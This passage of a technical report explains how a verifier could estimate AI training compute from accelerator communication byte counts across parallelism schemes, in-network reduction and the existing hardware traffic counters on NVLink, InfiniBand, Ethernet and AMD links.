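| One group of layers per GPU | 8.6 GB | 1.1 GB |
| Eight single-layer groups per GPU | 69 GB | 8.6 GB |

Chu and colleagues don't give a byte count, but they call data-parallel and pipeline volumes comparable. Because Meta interleaved its layers, this suggests a figure near 8.6 gigabytes, with each GPU sending a slice. A verifier who knew only that the run had 16 pipeline stages could get the byte count wrong by a factor of 64.

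### Expert parallelism: DeepSeek-V3

Sending tokens to experts on other accelerators requires an all-to-all exchange, in which every accelerator may send data to every other. Each expert layer needs one exchange to send out the activations and another to return the results, and the backward pass repeats both in reverse. If a layer sends c copies of each token, the four exchanges carry 4 × c × tokens × h values in total.

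The routing depends on the text, so nobody can know in advance exactly how much one accelerator will send to another. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this traffic semi-predictable. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the researchers found that all four exchanges in a layer used the same pattern of senders and receivers or its reverse, so the first exchange determined the other three. The traffic also became more even during training as the routing network learned to spread tokens among the experts.

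DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to estimate its expert traffic. The model has 61 layers, 58 of them with experts, and a width of 7,168. Each of those 58 layers has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 routed experts, eight of which process any given token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 GPUs, with the experts of each layer spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers. It used 16 pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism.

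The routing sends each token to eight experts on at most four servers. The token first travels over InfiniBand to one GPU on each of those servers, and that GPU passes it on over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. GPUs in each server then add up the experts' results for the token before sending the sum back over InfiniBand. The InfiniBand traffic therefore depends on the number of servers a token visits rather than the number of experts it uses.

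DeepSeek sends activations to the experts at one byte per value and returns the results at two. In the forward pass, each token generates at most 4 × 7,168 × 3 bytes of InfiniBand traffic, or 86 kilobytes per layer. With the backward pass and all 58 layers, the total is about 10 megabytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper on the model's hardware, gives the training compute as about 250 billion FLOP per token. That is 25,000 FLOP per InfiniBand byte, or somewhat more if some of a token's experts are on its own server. During training on 14.8 trillion tokens, each GPU would send roughly 70 petabytes of expert traffic over InfiniBand.

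This conversion also depends on how many experts each token uses, which can't be determined from a byte count. DeepSeek says the model could use up to 13 experts per token instead of eight with the same communication overhead, since a token could be sent to more experts within the same four servers. That would increase the compute but leave the InfiniBand byte count unchanged.

Serving DeepSeek-V3 also produces a lot of this kind of traffic. To generate answers, DeepSeek uses groups of 320 GPUs in 40 servers, with one expert per GPU, and sends tokens directly over InfiniBand. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* counts nine copies of each token, eight for the routed experts and one for the shared expert, so each generated token produces 194 kilobytes per expert layer, or about 11 megabytes across all layers. For each token, training produces at most 10 megabytes and does about three times as much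 arithmetic. Heavy InfiniBand traffic within such a group is therefore poor evidence of training. Far less traffic would cross a boundary around all 320 GPUs, but Scher and Thiergart's example of a group with restricted outside links has only 128 chips, which would be too few for this arrangement.

Tensor traffic could also mislead a verifier. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's NVLink is slower than the H100's. But it splits the attention blocks among four GPUs when serving the model, so tensor traffic on its H800s would be a sign of serving.

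### Context parallelism

Even with tensor parallelism, a very long text can need more memory than the accelerators holding a layer have. Context parallelism splits the text's tokens among accelerators. This adds no communication in the feed-forward blocks, but in the attention block a token may need information from any earlier part of the text, so the accelerators send each other keys and values. These are the lists of numbers that attention uses to look up and retrieve information about other tokens.

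In Meta's version, an all-gather in each layer gives every accelerator the keys and values for the whole sequence, and a reduce-scatter sums their gradients in the backward pass. If a group has g members and each holds k key and value numbers per token, each member sends sequence length × k × (g − 1)/g values per layer in the forward pass and the same number in the backward pass.

For the 405B model, k is only 256 on each GPU, because many attention heads share the same keys and values. Meta trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens with g = 16 and 16 sequences per step. At two bytes per value, each GPU sent about 8 gigabytes in the forward pass and about as much in the backward pass. Chu and colleagues describe the volume as similar to pipeline traffic. The exchange crossed the Ethernet network because tensor parallelism used all eight GPUs in each server.

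Longer sequences change the ratio of tensor-parallel bytes to compute, because attention adds computation per token while tensor-parallel traffic per token stays the same. In the formula of Narayanan and colleagues, the attention term adds 8% to the computation for sequences of 8,192 tokens and 133% for sequences of 131,072. The formula counts every pair of tokens, so software that skips the pairs a model ignores would do less computation for the same traffic.

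Serving can use context parallelism too. Meta (2025) spread a 128,000-token prompt for the 405B model over 16 servers and processed it in 3.8 seconds. The servers exchanged either keys and values or the queries that look them up.

### Why a count for each link is worth more than a total

The share of each kind of traffic varies widely between runs. Li and colleagues measured it for three conventional GPT models with 39 to 145 billion parameters and found that tensor traffic made up more than 99% of the volume. The measurements matched what they had calculated from the architecture and layout before the runs. In *UB-Mesh*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated the shares for one of Huawei's mixture-of-experts models, with 2 trillion parameters. Tensor parallelism accounted for 53%, context parallelism (which they call sequence parallelism) for 44%, and expert, gradient and pipeline traffic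 together for 3%. DeepSeek-V3's training had no tensor traffic.

A single total does not show how much of the traffic leaves the server. In the 405B run, tensor, gradient and pipeline traffic add up to about 258 gigabytes per GPU per step, taking 8.6 gigabytes for the pipeline. If eight GPUs in one server serve the same model, with each weight stored in one byte so that the model fits, each GPU sends about 14 megabytes per token and reaches the same total after about 18,000 tokens. In training, about 21 of the 258 gigabytes leave the server. In serving, the GPUs exchange all the activations over NVLink, and little more than the text of the requests and answers crosses the network.

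Separate counts can also supply the number of tokens per replica per step, q, which a verifier can't get from gradient traffic alone. A layer has about 12h² parameters, so each accelerator sends about 24h²/p gradient values for it per step. Dividing the tensor traffic by this gives

tensor bytes / gradient bytes ≈ q(p − 1)/3h.

In the 405B run, the ratio is 18.7, which gives the correct q of about 131,000 when h = 16,384 and p = 8. The verifier can use it to see how often the replicas synchronised relative to the work they did. It isn't an independent check on the compute estimate, because it relies on the same width and tensor count.

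Even a separate counter for each link can mix different kinds of traffic. Meta's network ports carried both gradients and pipeline transfers, so a verifier who treated all 21 gigabytes as gradients would estimate q at about 78,000, which is 40% too low. Timing could help separate the two, since pipeline transfers continue throughout a step while the gradient exchange can wait until near the end. In the GPT-145B run, Li and colleagues saw regular bursts of communication separated by computation, with one block of tensor and pipeline transfers for each micro-batch in each direction.

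Records of which GPUs communicate would help more. Li and colleagues trained their 39-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, once with four-way tensor parallelism and four pipeline stages, and once with eight-way tensor parallelism and two stages. Each layout determined the map of traffic between pairs of GPUs, and the two maps looked clearly different. A verifier with such a map could probably work out p and the number of stages without asking the developer.

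The link alone is a less reliable label. In the earlier example of plain data parallelism on two eight-accelerator servers, a ring through all the accelerators can have 14 of its 16 connections inside the servers, so most of the gradient traffic would appear on NVLink. New hardware also shifts traffic between counters. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs by NVLink, so DeepSeek's group of 64 training GPUs would fit inside one system, and its expert traffic would disappear from the InfiniBand counters without any change to the model.

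The table gives the usual arrangement on servers with eight GPUs.

| Kind of parallelism | What the bytes scale with | Usual link | What a verifier could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Parameters per accelerator × steps | InfiniBand or Ethernet | That replicas are training together; compute, if q is known |
| Tensor | Tokens × width × layers per accelerator | NVLink | Compute, if width, p and whether the model is training are known |
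| Pipeline | Tokens × width × groups of layers per accelerator | InfiniBand or Ethernet | Which servers share a replica; tokens processed, if width and schedule are known |
| Expert | Tokens × width × copies of each token × expert layers | InfiniBand, then NVLink | Tokens processed, if the routing is known; little about training or serving |
| Context | Tokens × size of keys and values × layers per accelerator | InfiniBand or Ethernet | That the model is handling long texts, in training or serving |

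## How switches that add gradients lower the count

The counts so far assume that the accelerators add up the gradients themselves, but some switches can do this for them. With in-network reduction, each accelerator sends its gradients to the switch once, and the switch sums them and sends every accelerator a copy of the result. This can cut the bytes each accelerator sends by almost half without changing the model, the data or the training compute.

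### One all-reduce, counted two ways

Suppose eight GPUs in one server each hold a full replica of the 1-billion-parameter model and need to combine their 2-gigabyte gradients. In a ring, each GPU sends 14 segments and receives 14, each an eighth of the gradient. This comes to 3.5 gigabytes in each direction, or 1.75 times the gradient's size.

When the switch adds the gradients, a GPU only has to send its gradient once and receive the sum once, as Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *In-Network Collective Operations*. That is 2 gigabytes in each direction.

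Nvidia's version for NVLink, called NVLink SHARP, sends slightly more than that. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2026) attributes the extra bytes to the GPUs still running the operation. Each GPU handles one of the eight segments. The first GPU requests the sum of segment 1 from the switch, which passes the request to all eight GPUs. Each sends its copy, and the switch adds the copies and returns the sum to the first GPU. The other GPUs do the same for segments 2 to 8. By then each GPU has sent all eight of its segments and holds one finished segment, which it sends back to the switch to be copied to all eight GPUs, so it sends nine segments in total. The switch can't distribute the sum straight away because the GPU requests it with a load instruction, and the result of a load has to go to the GPU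 that issued it.

| Eight GPUs, 2 GB gradient | Segments sent by each GPU | Sent by each GPU | Received by each GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 14 | 3.5 GB | 3.5 GB |
| NVLink SHARP | 9 | 2.25 GB | 2.25 GB |
| Switch that distributes the sum directly | 8 | 2 GB | 2 GB |

Nvidia gives a matching count in *Upgrading Multi-GPU Interconnectivity with the Third-Generation NVIDIA NVSwitch*. For N GPUs, it lists 4N read and write operations at each GPU without SHARP and 2N + 2 with SHARP, and describes this as "approximately halving" the number. With eight GPUs, 2N + 2 is 18, or nine in each direction. The 4N is rounded up. A ring of eight GPUs needs 28 operations, not 32, so the actual saving is 36%.

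The saving grows with the number of GPUs in the group. With N GPUs, a ring sends 2(N − 1)/N times the gradient's size and NVLink SHARP sends (N + 1)/N times. The two are equal with three GPUs. With the 72 GPUs of a GB200 NVL72 system, the ring sends 1.97 times the gradient's size and NVLink SHARP sends 1.01 times.

### The effect on tensor traffic

Tensor-parallel all-reduces usually run over NVLink, so NVLink SHARP affects them too. If Meta had used it within its groups of eight GPUs when training Llama 3.1 405B, each GPU would have sent about 152 gigabytes of tensor traffic per step instead of 237. Compute per tensor byte would have been 9h/(p + 1), or about 16,400 FLOP, instead of 4.5h/(p − 1), or about 10,500 FLOP.

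Adding in the switch also makes training harder to tell from serving. With NVLink SHARP, serving the 405B model does 6h/(p + 1), or about 10,900 FLOP per tensor byte, which is close to the figure for training with a ring. A verifier who knew the model's width and the number of GPUs, but not whether the switch was adding, could easily mistake serving for training or the reverse. The case is realistic, because Jiang and colleagues had NVLink SHARP on when they profiled Llama 2 and Mixtral models answering prompts on eight H200 GPUs.

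### Which switches can add

The idea came from supercomputing. *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation Protocol (SHArP)* (Graham, Bureddy and colleagues, 2016) describes a design for InfiniBand from Mellanox, a company that Nvidia later bought. The switches form a tree. Each switch adds the values from below and passes the sum up, and the top switch sends the total back down. *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP) Streaming-Aggregation Hardware Design and Evaluation* (Graham, Levi and colleagues, 2020) describes a later streaming mode suited to long messages such as gradients.

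A tree of switches also lowers the counts on the links between switches. A partial sum is the same length as one gradient, however many it combines. A meter on a cable between two switches would therefore read the same whether three or three hundred accelerators were training below it.

Nvidia brought SHARP to NVLink with the switches it built for the H100. These switches can add 16-, 32- and 64-bit floating-point numbers. Many developers now store values in 8 bits with a separate scale factor for each block, and Jiang and colleagues report that even Nvidia's Rubin-generation switches can't add numbers in that form. Serving software therefore keeps 16-bit values for these operations. This helps a verifier slightly, because b was probably at least 2 if NVLink SHARP was on.

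Other manufacturers are following. Version 2.0 of UALink, an open alternative to NVLink, lets switches carry out all-reduce, reduce-scatter and related operations (Shukla, 2026, *Four Ways UALink 2.0 Advances AI Scale Up*). In version 1.0, software on the accelerators handled all of these. The UALink consortium published version 2.0 in April, before hardware based on version 1.0 had reached the market (*UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects*). The Ultra Ethernet Consortium added in-network reduction to its specification on 12 October (Kerner, 2026, *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks*). Hoefler and colleagues, several of whom work on that specification, expect adoption to remain gradual for some years, starting with single-switch systems.

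In-network reduction can make training only modestly faster. In one performance model, it cuts an 8-gibibyte all-reduce from 352 to 151 milliseconds, but if accelerators spend 20% of each step waiting for communication, total training time falls by only 11%. A developer could reasonably turn the feature on or leave it off, so a verifier can't assume it was on just because the hardware supports it.

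Nvidia rates an eight-GPU H100 server at three times the reduction bandwidth of its A100 predecessor. Faster links account for a factor of 1.5, leaving a factor of two for SHARP, consistent with Nvidia's rounded operation count. For 256 GPUs, the rated advantage is 4.5 times, but the H100 system also uses NVLink instead of InfiniBand between servers, so the comparison doesn't isolate SHARP's effect.

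With small messages, delay matters more than volume, so engineers sometimes send more bytes to save time. *SiFAR* (2026), a method for serving models, has every GPU request the entire sum from the switch instead of one segment. With eight GPUs and a 64-kilobyte message, each GPU supplies its data eight times. It therefore sends 512 kilobytes, more than four times the 112 kilobytes it would send in a ring, and receives 64.

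### Sharded training and the direction of the count

In a complete all-reduce through the switch, each GPU sends as many bytes as it receives, but the two counts differ in each half of the operation. In a reduce-scatter over NVLink SHARP, each GPU sends its full gradient and receives only its segment of the summed gradient. In an all-gather, it sends that one segment and receives the whole summed gradient.

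Full sharding uses two all-gathers and one reduce-scatter per step, which upsets the balance.

| Full sharding, multiples of the gradient's size | Sent by each GPU | Received by each GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, 8 GPUs | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| NVLink SHARP, 8 GPUs | 1.25 | 2.13 |
| Ring, very large group | 3 | 3 |
| Switch, very large group | 1 | 2 |

A verifier who counted only sent bytes and assumed a ring algorithm could underestimate the compute by up to two-thirds, a bigger error than with a plain all-reduce.

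Whether this happens depends partly on the version of NCCL, the Nvidia library that most training software on its GPUs uses to exchange data. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined version 2.19.1, which could use NVLink SHARP for all three operations but InfiniBand SHARP only for all-reduce. According to Nvidia, version 2.27 extended SHARP to all-gather and reduce-scatter on both kinds of link. A software update could therefore change the traffic of an otherwise identical run.

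### The library chooses the route

Even when no switch adds gradients, the same all-reduce can produce different byte counts on the same GPU, depending on the method used. Unless the user sets the method, NCCL selects one at run time based on message size, cluster layout and its own performance estimates. Hu and colleagues timed the two main methods on 16 servers of the Swiss supercomputer Alps and found that rings were faster for large messages and trees for small ones.

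NCCL's tree branches only between servers, and inside a server it links the GPUs in a chain. Partial sums travel along the chain to one end, and the full sum travels back. In a chain of eight, the six GPUs in the middle each send two gradients' worth of data, one in each direction, and the two at the ends send one each. The total is 14 gradients, the same as in a ring. But a verifier who read only one GPU's meter and assumed a ring would get an estimate 43% too low from a GPU at an end, or 14% too high from one in the middle.

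*Snoopie* (2026), a tool that records traffic between GPUs, measured visibly smaller volumes for the first and last of eight GPUs than for the rest in a test all-reduce with NCCL's tree method. With the ring method, all eight GPUs had nearly equal volumes.

NCCL can also add bytes. For small messages, it may use a protocol that doubles the traffic by attaching a 4-byte flag to every 4 bytes of data, so the receiver can detect the data as soon as it arrives. Another protocol adds 8 bytes of flags to every 120 bytes of data, or about 7%. Large gradient exchanges between servers normally use a third protocol without flags, so the overhead mostly affects small messages, such as those sent when a model generates an answer one token at a time.

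### Bytes that belong to another GPU

Much of what a GPU sends is data that it relays from other GPUs. In the eight-GPU ring, each GPU sends 14 segments, six of which are finished sums that it received from one neighbour and passes unchanged to the next. A middle GPU in a chain also relays the total to the GPUs behind it. In DeepSeek-V3's training, GPUs relayed tokens to experts on other GPUs in the same server, which added to their byte counts but not to their computation.

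Forwarding also affects which network port records the traffic. In the 16-accelerator example, a single ring through both servers has one connection leaving each server. The accelerator at that connection sends 3.75 gigabytes over the network per step, and the other seven send nothing over it. *Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* (2026) describes a more even arrangement, in which each GPU collects its server's values for one part of the data over NVLink, exchanges them over the network and distributes the result within the server. Each accelerator would then send 0.25 gigabytes over the network, or 2 gigabytes per server, but would still send 3.75 gigabytes in total over all its links.

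Hoefler and colleagues describe network cards that forward incoming data directly to the next machine while storing a copy in local memory. In a ring of eight machines with one GPU each, the card could forward the six finished segments without fetching them from the GPU. The GPU would then send eight segments over PCIe while its network port sent 14, so accurate byte counts at those two points would differ by a factor of 1.75.

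### Correcting the count

To correct for this, a verifier first needs to know the generation of the switches. For example, the NVLink switches in Nvidia's H100 servers can add gradients, while those in its A100 servers can't. The verifier then needs to know whether in-switch addition was on for each group of accelerators, because a single run can mix methods. Nvidia's SHARP documentation describes a setting that enables it only for groups of a certain size. The owner controls such settings, so the verifier would need to check any declaration about them.

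The switches could supply some of the evidence. Before a switch can add values for a group of accelerators, the system has to set up the group and its tree of switches. A trustworthy log of these set-ups would show which accelerators were combining their data, which byte totals can't show. Byte counts at the switch ports would also help in some cases. With a ring, a group's accelerators send as many bytes through those ports as they receive. Under full sharding with NVLink SHARP, eight GPUs would together send the switch the equivalent of 10 gradients per step and receive 17. In a plain all-reduce, the bytes sent and received are equal whether or not the switch does the adding, so comparing them wouldn't show which method was used.

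A wrong assumption about whether a switch does the adding also makes the estimate of q, the tokens per replica per step, wrong when it is calculated from the ratio of tensor to gradient traffic. If the 405B run had used NVLink SHARP inside servers and rings between them, the ring formula would have given a q of about 84,000 instead of 131,000.

For gradient traffic alone, ignoring the switch underestimates compute by at most a factor of two with ordinary all-reduces. If switches had added the gradients in Meta's run, the ring formula would have put its compute at 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25, the same error as assuming half the correct q. Uncertainty about q can be far larger. In the Olmo-core run described earlier, growth in the batch size alone could change the compute per gradient byte 24-fold. But the two errors multiply, and a factor of two is enough to make a run of 1.5 ×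 10^25 FLOP appear to fall below the EU threshold.

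## What existing NVLink, InfiniBand and Ethernet counters record

The byte counts so far come from formulas. A verifier would have to read them from counters that manufacturers build into GPUs, network cards and switches to help engineers find faults and slow links. The manufacturers' documentation defines what each counter should record, but it can't show that a counter is accurate or that nobody changed the reading on its way to the verifier.

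A counter can measure the bytes sent over a whole training run only if it keeps a running total from a known starting point and is large enough to hold that total. A 32-bit counter holds values up to about 4.3 billion. At that limit, it may wrap (start again from zero) or stop. Someone who reads a wrapping counter often enough can correct for each wrap, but a stopped counter does not record later traffic.

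### NVLink

Programs read the counters on Nvidia's GPUs through two layers of software. NVML, the Nvidia Management Library, gets readings from the driver on one server. DCGM, the Data Center GPU Manager, monitors GPUs across a data centre and gives each kind of reading a numbered field.

Nvidia's *Field Identifiers* lists DCGM fields for the bytes sent and received over NVLink, both for the whole GPU and for each link. These fields count packet headers (the addressing and control information sent with the data) as well as the data itself, called the payload. The PCIe fields also count both. Earlier editions of Nvidia's DCGM user guide described the NVLink figure as excluding headers, so a verifier should send a known amount of data and check what the installed version reports. Nvidia's *Field Value Enums* lists separate NVML counts for payload alone and for payload plus protocol overhead,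 both in units of 1,024 bytes.

Some NVLink and PCIe readings are rates that can be mistaken for totals. The main DCGM fields for both have names ending in "BYTES", but Nvidia's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists them as gauges, meaning values that can go down as well as up, and describes the PCIe ones as bytes per second. The NVML readings in Nvidia's *GPM Enums* are also rates, in mebibytes per second for each link.

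A verifier has to multiply each rate reading by the time it covers and add up the results to get a volume. Omnia, a toolkit for running clusters, collects GPU readings every 10 seconds by default (Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*). In the 16-accelerator example, about ten training steps pass in that time. If each reading is an average over the full ten seconds, the sum is correct. If it covers only the latest second, nine-tenths of the traffic goes unrecorded, and the verifier has to assume that it was similar to the recorded tenth.

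DCGM also has true running totals for NVLink, but Nvidia supports them only from fifth-generation NVLink, which arrived with its Blackwell GPUs. The H100 has the fourth generation, so NVML's pair of counts is probably the better choice there. Nvidia calls these counts "throughput" but gives their unit as kibibytes, not kibibytes per second, which suggests they are running totals.

A 64-bit byte counter would be large enough. Each GPU in Meta's 405B run sent about 220 petabytes of tensor traffic, which would use about 1% of the counter's range.

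It is less clear when the count starts. Owners used to be able to reset the NVLink traffic counters, freeze them or change what they counted. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* now marks all of these functions as no longer supported, although users can still reset the error counters. That helps a verifier, but restarting a machine or reloading its driver may still clear the total. Nvidia says that its energy count runs from the last time the driver loaded. It gives no starting point for the byte totals in DCGM, but a verifier should probably expect them to start at the same point. Reloading the driver halfway through a run would then erase the first half of the count unless someone had already recorded it.

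Nvidia's Rubin GPUs add a short history of readings. About every 100 milliseconds, the system stores a count for each link in flits, the small fixed-size units in which NVLink carries data. Nvidia intends programs to collect these samples about every two seconds and warns that waiting longer can lose some of them. If the samples come from a running count, losing one removes detail about timing but doesn't change the byte total. A training step in Meta's 405B run took roughly six seconds, so this method would give about 60 readings per step, perhaps enough to pick out the gradient exchange. A Rubin GPU can have 36 links, so recording both directions would produce 720 readings per second per GPU, or about 12 million per second for a cluster the size of Meta's.

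All of these counters cover the whole GPU or link. If two programs share a GPU, the counters add their traffic together.

The switches inside an NVLink system also have counters. DCGM can read the traffic sent and received at each switch port and identify the device at the other end of the link. The verifier can compare these readings with the GPU counters, since the bytes a GPU sends should match those that arrive at the switch. A mismatch could expose a faulty counter or a careless forgery, though an owner who controls both devices could change both numbers. DCGM also reports which GPUs belong to the same NVLink fabric, which shows that they could exchange data but not that they did.

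### PCIe and the link to the CPU

DCGM's catalogue lists running totals of the bytes a GPU has sent and received over PCIe. It has a note limiting the NVLink totals to newer links, but no such note for the PCIe totals. NVML has its own PCIe counts, which Nvidia warns can wrap. If such a counter were 32 bits wide and counted single bytes, it would wrap about 15 times a second on an H100's PCIe link at full speed, far too often for ordinary monitoring software to track.

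Headers matter more on PCIe than on most links. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What does the metric "pcie throughput" mean specifically?* explains that the PCIe figures in Nvidia's profiling tools include any headers sent across the bus. A PCIe packet with 256 bytes of payload typically carries another 20 to 30 bytes of headers and control information, so the reading would be about 10% higher than the payload.

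PCIe carries commands, training data and saved copies of the model as well as whatever the GPU sends to a network card, so a high reading on a PCIe counter doesn't show how much data went to other GPUs.

In some newer systems, such as those that pair a GPU with Nvidia's own CPU, the chips communicate over a direct link called NVLink-C2C instead of PCIe. DCGM has separate fields for all the bytes sent over this link and for the data alone. A verifier may also be able to take a reading from the CPU's side. The Linux kernel documentation's *NVIDIA Tegra410 SoC Uncore Performance Monitoring Unit (PMU)* lists separate monitoring units for PCIe and NVLink-C2C on one of Nvidia's processors.

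DCGM is much less useful for measuring traffic between servers. Its fields for Nvidia's ConnectX network cards cover health, temperature, errors and the state of the PCIe connection, but not the bytes that cross the network. A verifier has to get byte counts from the counters on the cards and switches.

### InfiniBand

Each InfiniBand port, on a card or a switch, counts the data it sends and receives. According to *Nvidia's Supported Port Counters and Events*, part of the manual for its InfiniBand management software, the transmit counter counts everything between the marker that starts a packet and its final checksum, including headers. It excludes the link packets that ports exchange to control the flow of data, but may include packets with errors. With 4,096 bytes of payload per packet, headers add only about 0.6%.

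Misinterpreting the units could cause a much larger error, a factor of four, because the manual labels the counter "in bytes" but defines it as the number of bytes divided by four. The manual's entry for received data, read literally, excludes the bytes that the transmit counter includes, which is probably a misprint.

Older counters also run out quickly. Red Hat's *InfiniBand performance counter stops counting at 4.3 billion* describes Mellanox cards on versions 6 and 7 of its Linux system whose data and packet counters stopped at 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit value. As each unit is four bytes, a data counter stops after 17.2 gigabytes. At 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, a port would fill the counter in

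17.2 / 50 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

In the 16-accelerator example, one accelerator in each server sends 3.75 gigabytes over the network per step. Its port's data counter, which goes up by one for every four bytes, would stop during the fifth of the run's 20,000 steps. The packet counter goes up by one for each packet, so it would last longer, about six minutes of continuous traffic with full-sized packets.

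Current InfiniBand equipment also has 64-bit counters, which use the same four-byte units and would take about 47 years to fill at 400 gigabits per second. Their use is limited because administrators can clear them with ordinary diagnostic tools. Administrators can also read every port from a single management station, which would be convenient for an inspector, but that station normally belongs to the equipment's owner too.

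### Ethernet

The byte counts that Linux ordinarily keeps for each network card usually miss most of the traffic on an AI cluster. These counts generally include only the packets that the operating system handles. AI clusters use RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which network cards move data directly between the memories of different machines without involving the operating system.

Meta trained its 405B model over an Ethernet network with RDMA, so the operating system's statistics might have shown almost none of the gradient and pipeline traffic between servers. By the earlier estimates, each GPU sent about 21 gigabytes of this traffic per step, or roughly 20 petabytes over the run.

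Counters lower in the hardware give a more complete total. Nvidia's ConnectX cards count bytes at the physical port, including both RDMA and ordinary traffic, and also count RDMA traffic separately. A verifier could use the physical-port total and check it against the count from the port at the other end of the cable.

Ethernet switches usually offer both 32-bit and 64-bit byte counters through SNMP, a standard protocol for managing network equipment. At 400 gigabits per second, a 32-bit counter wraps around to zero in less than a tenth of a second, while a 64-bit counter takes nearly 12 years. The standard also defines a field that records when an interface's counters were last interrupted, so a reader can tell whether a total covers the whole period. A meter for verification would need a similar record.

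Ethernet byte counts include packet headers, which are larger for RDMA over Ethernet than for InfiniBand. The Ethernet headers add about 1.5% when each packet carries 4,096 bytes of payload and about 6% when it carries 1,024. Even 6% is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of tokens each replica processes per step.

### AMD's GPUs

xGMI is AMD's counterpart to NVLink. According to AMD's *XGMI, PCIe, and SDMA metrics sampling and monitoring*, the company's profiling software can report the accumulated data read and written over each xGMI link, in kilobytes. A cumulative total is closer to what a verifier needs than a transfer rate. The software returns "N/A" where the hardware or driver doesn't support a reading.

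Another AMD tool makes the same xGMI totals available to cluster-monitoring software, but only on machines that run it directly. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* marks the totals as unavailable under a hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. A cloud company that rents out virtual machines therefore couldn't use this tool to get the totals from the hypervisor, although it might be a more neutral source of readings than the developer who rents the machines.

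PCIe coverage is worse. AMD lists separate running totals for bytes sent and received as an upcoming feature that no platform yet supports. For now, it has a combined figure for both directions. The tool's documentation calls this figure "accumulated" but gives it in gigabytes per second, while the profiling software's documentation gives accumulated PCIe traffic in megabytes. For the current rate, one uses megabits per second and the other megabytes per second, which differ by a factor of eight.

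AMD also counts xGMI traffic in "beats" of 32 bytes. Its formula for converting beats to bytes per second has no factor of 32, so a verifier would have to test whether the software has already applied that factor.

### From an engineering counter to a meter

An owner has little reason to falsify these readings when using them to repair a slow cluster, but a legal threshold would provide one. Omnia collects GPU readings from the driver on each server. The owner normally controls the driver, the operating system and the monitoring software, and could change the readings in any of them even if the hardware counted correctly. For this reason, Ansari gives a low rating to reusing the H100's counters against an owner who wants to cheat.

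Sending the readings to the manufacturer would help only partly. In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional service for monitoring fleets of GPUs. Customers install the software themselves, and it sends readings to a portal Nvidia hosts. An owner would find it harder to alter readings stored there, but could still falsify new ones before they left the server, or choose not to install the software.

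A verification meter would need to store its total where the server's software can't change it and preserve it when the power goes off. The chip would sign each reading with a private key, as O'Gara and colleagues propose for measurements of computing activity. The signature should also cover a random number the verifier has just supplied, so that the owner can't reuse an old reading. A count of restarts and interruptions would show whether any period was missing.

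Nvidia's GPUs already have part of what a signed byte meter would need. Among the items that NVML handles, Nvidia lists a GPU certificate and an attestation report, which is a signed statement that lets an outsider check a device's firmware and settings. The report supports confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's work even from the operator of the machine. Adding byte totals to the report might be the quickest way to build a signed meter, although Nvidia would have to redesign the firmware and perhaps the counters.

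Confidential computing also conflicts with metering. On the H100, Nvidia disables the performance counters when confidential computing is fully on, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. A separate developer mode turns them back on but removes the security protections. DCGM can report whether confidential computing is on, so a verifier could at least learn why some readings were missing. A meter that reported only one total per day would reveal much less than a counter that anyone could read many times a second.

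Besides signed readings from the GPU itself, the verifier would need signed meters on the network cards or switches, a list of all the devices, and some protection against data that leaves by an unmetered path.

If a manufacturer built all this, it could use the same system to sign a measure of computation. DCGM already keeps a running count of the cycles in which a GPU's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, were active. This count is closer than any byte count to the quantity used in the laws.

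The table rates how well each existing counter would serve as a lifetime byte total, assuming the owner is honest. None would be adequate against a dishonest owner.

| Counter | Unit and treatment of headers | Total or rate | Fitness for a lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, main DCGM fields | Bytes, with headers | Rate | Poor; depends on complete sampling |
| NVLink, DCGM totals | Bytes | Total | Good between resets; fifth-generation NVLink or later |
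| NVLink, NVML counts | Kibibytes, with or without overhead | Probably a total | Fair; starting point needs checking |
| NVLink, Rubin samples | Flits | Frequent samples of a count | Fair; best for timing |
| PCIe, DCGM totals | Bytes | Total | Fair; mixes traffic to the host and to network cards |
| PCIe, NVML counts | Bytes | Total that can wrap | Poor unless read often enough |
| NVLink-C2C | Bytes in DCGM, with or without headers; mebibytes per second in NVML | Rate in NVML | Poor; depends on complete sampling |
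| InfiniBand, 32-bit | Four bytes, with headers | Total that stops at 17.2 GB | Unusable |
| InfiniBand, 64-bit | Four bytes, with headers | Total | Good until someone clears it |
| Ethernet, operating-system statistics | Bytes, with headers | Total | Unusable for most RDMA traffic |
| Ethernet, 64-bit port counters | Bytes, with headers | Total | Good between resets |
| AMD xGMI | Kilobytes | Total | Fair; unavailable under a hypervisor |
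| AMD PCIe | Documentation disagrees | Total for both directions | Poor; can't isolate sent bytes |

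## Traffic that reaches other machines through PCIe and host memory

Each of these counters covers one kind of link, but a GPU can send data to another machine by several routes. A meter on only one route will undercount the traffic, even if the counter is accurate and the owner is honest. A complete meter has to cover every connection through which data can leave the chip. The verifier then has to work out which of the counted bytes went to other accelerators.

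### The ways out of a GPU

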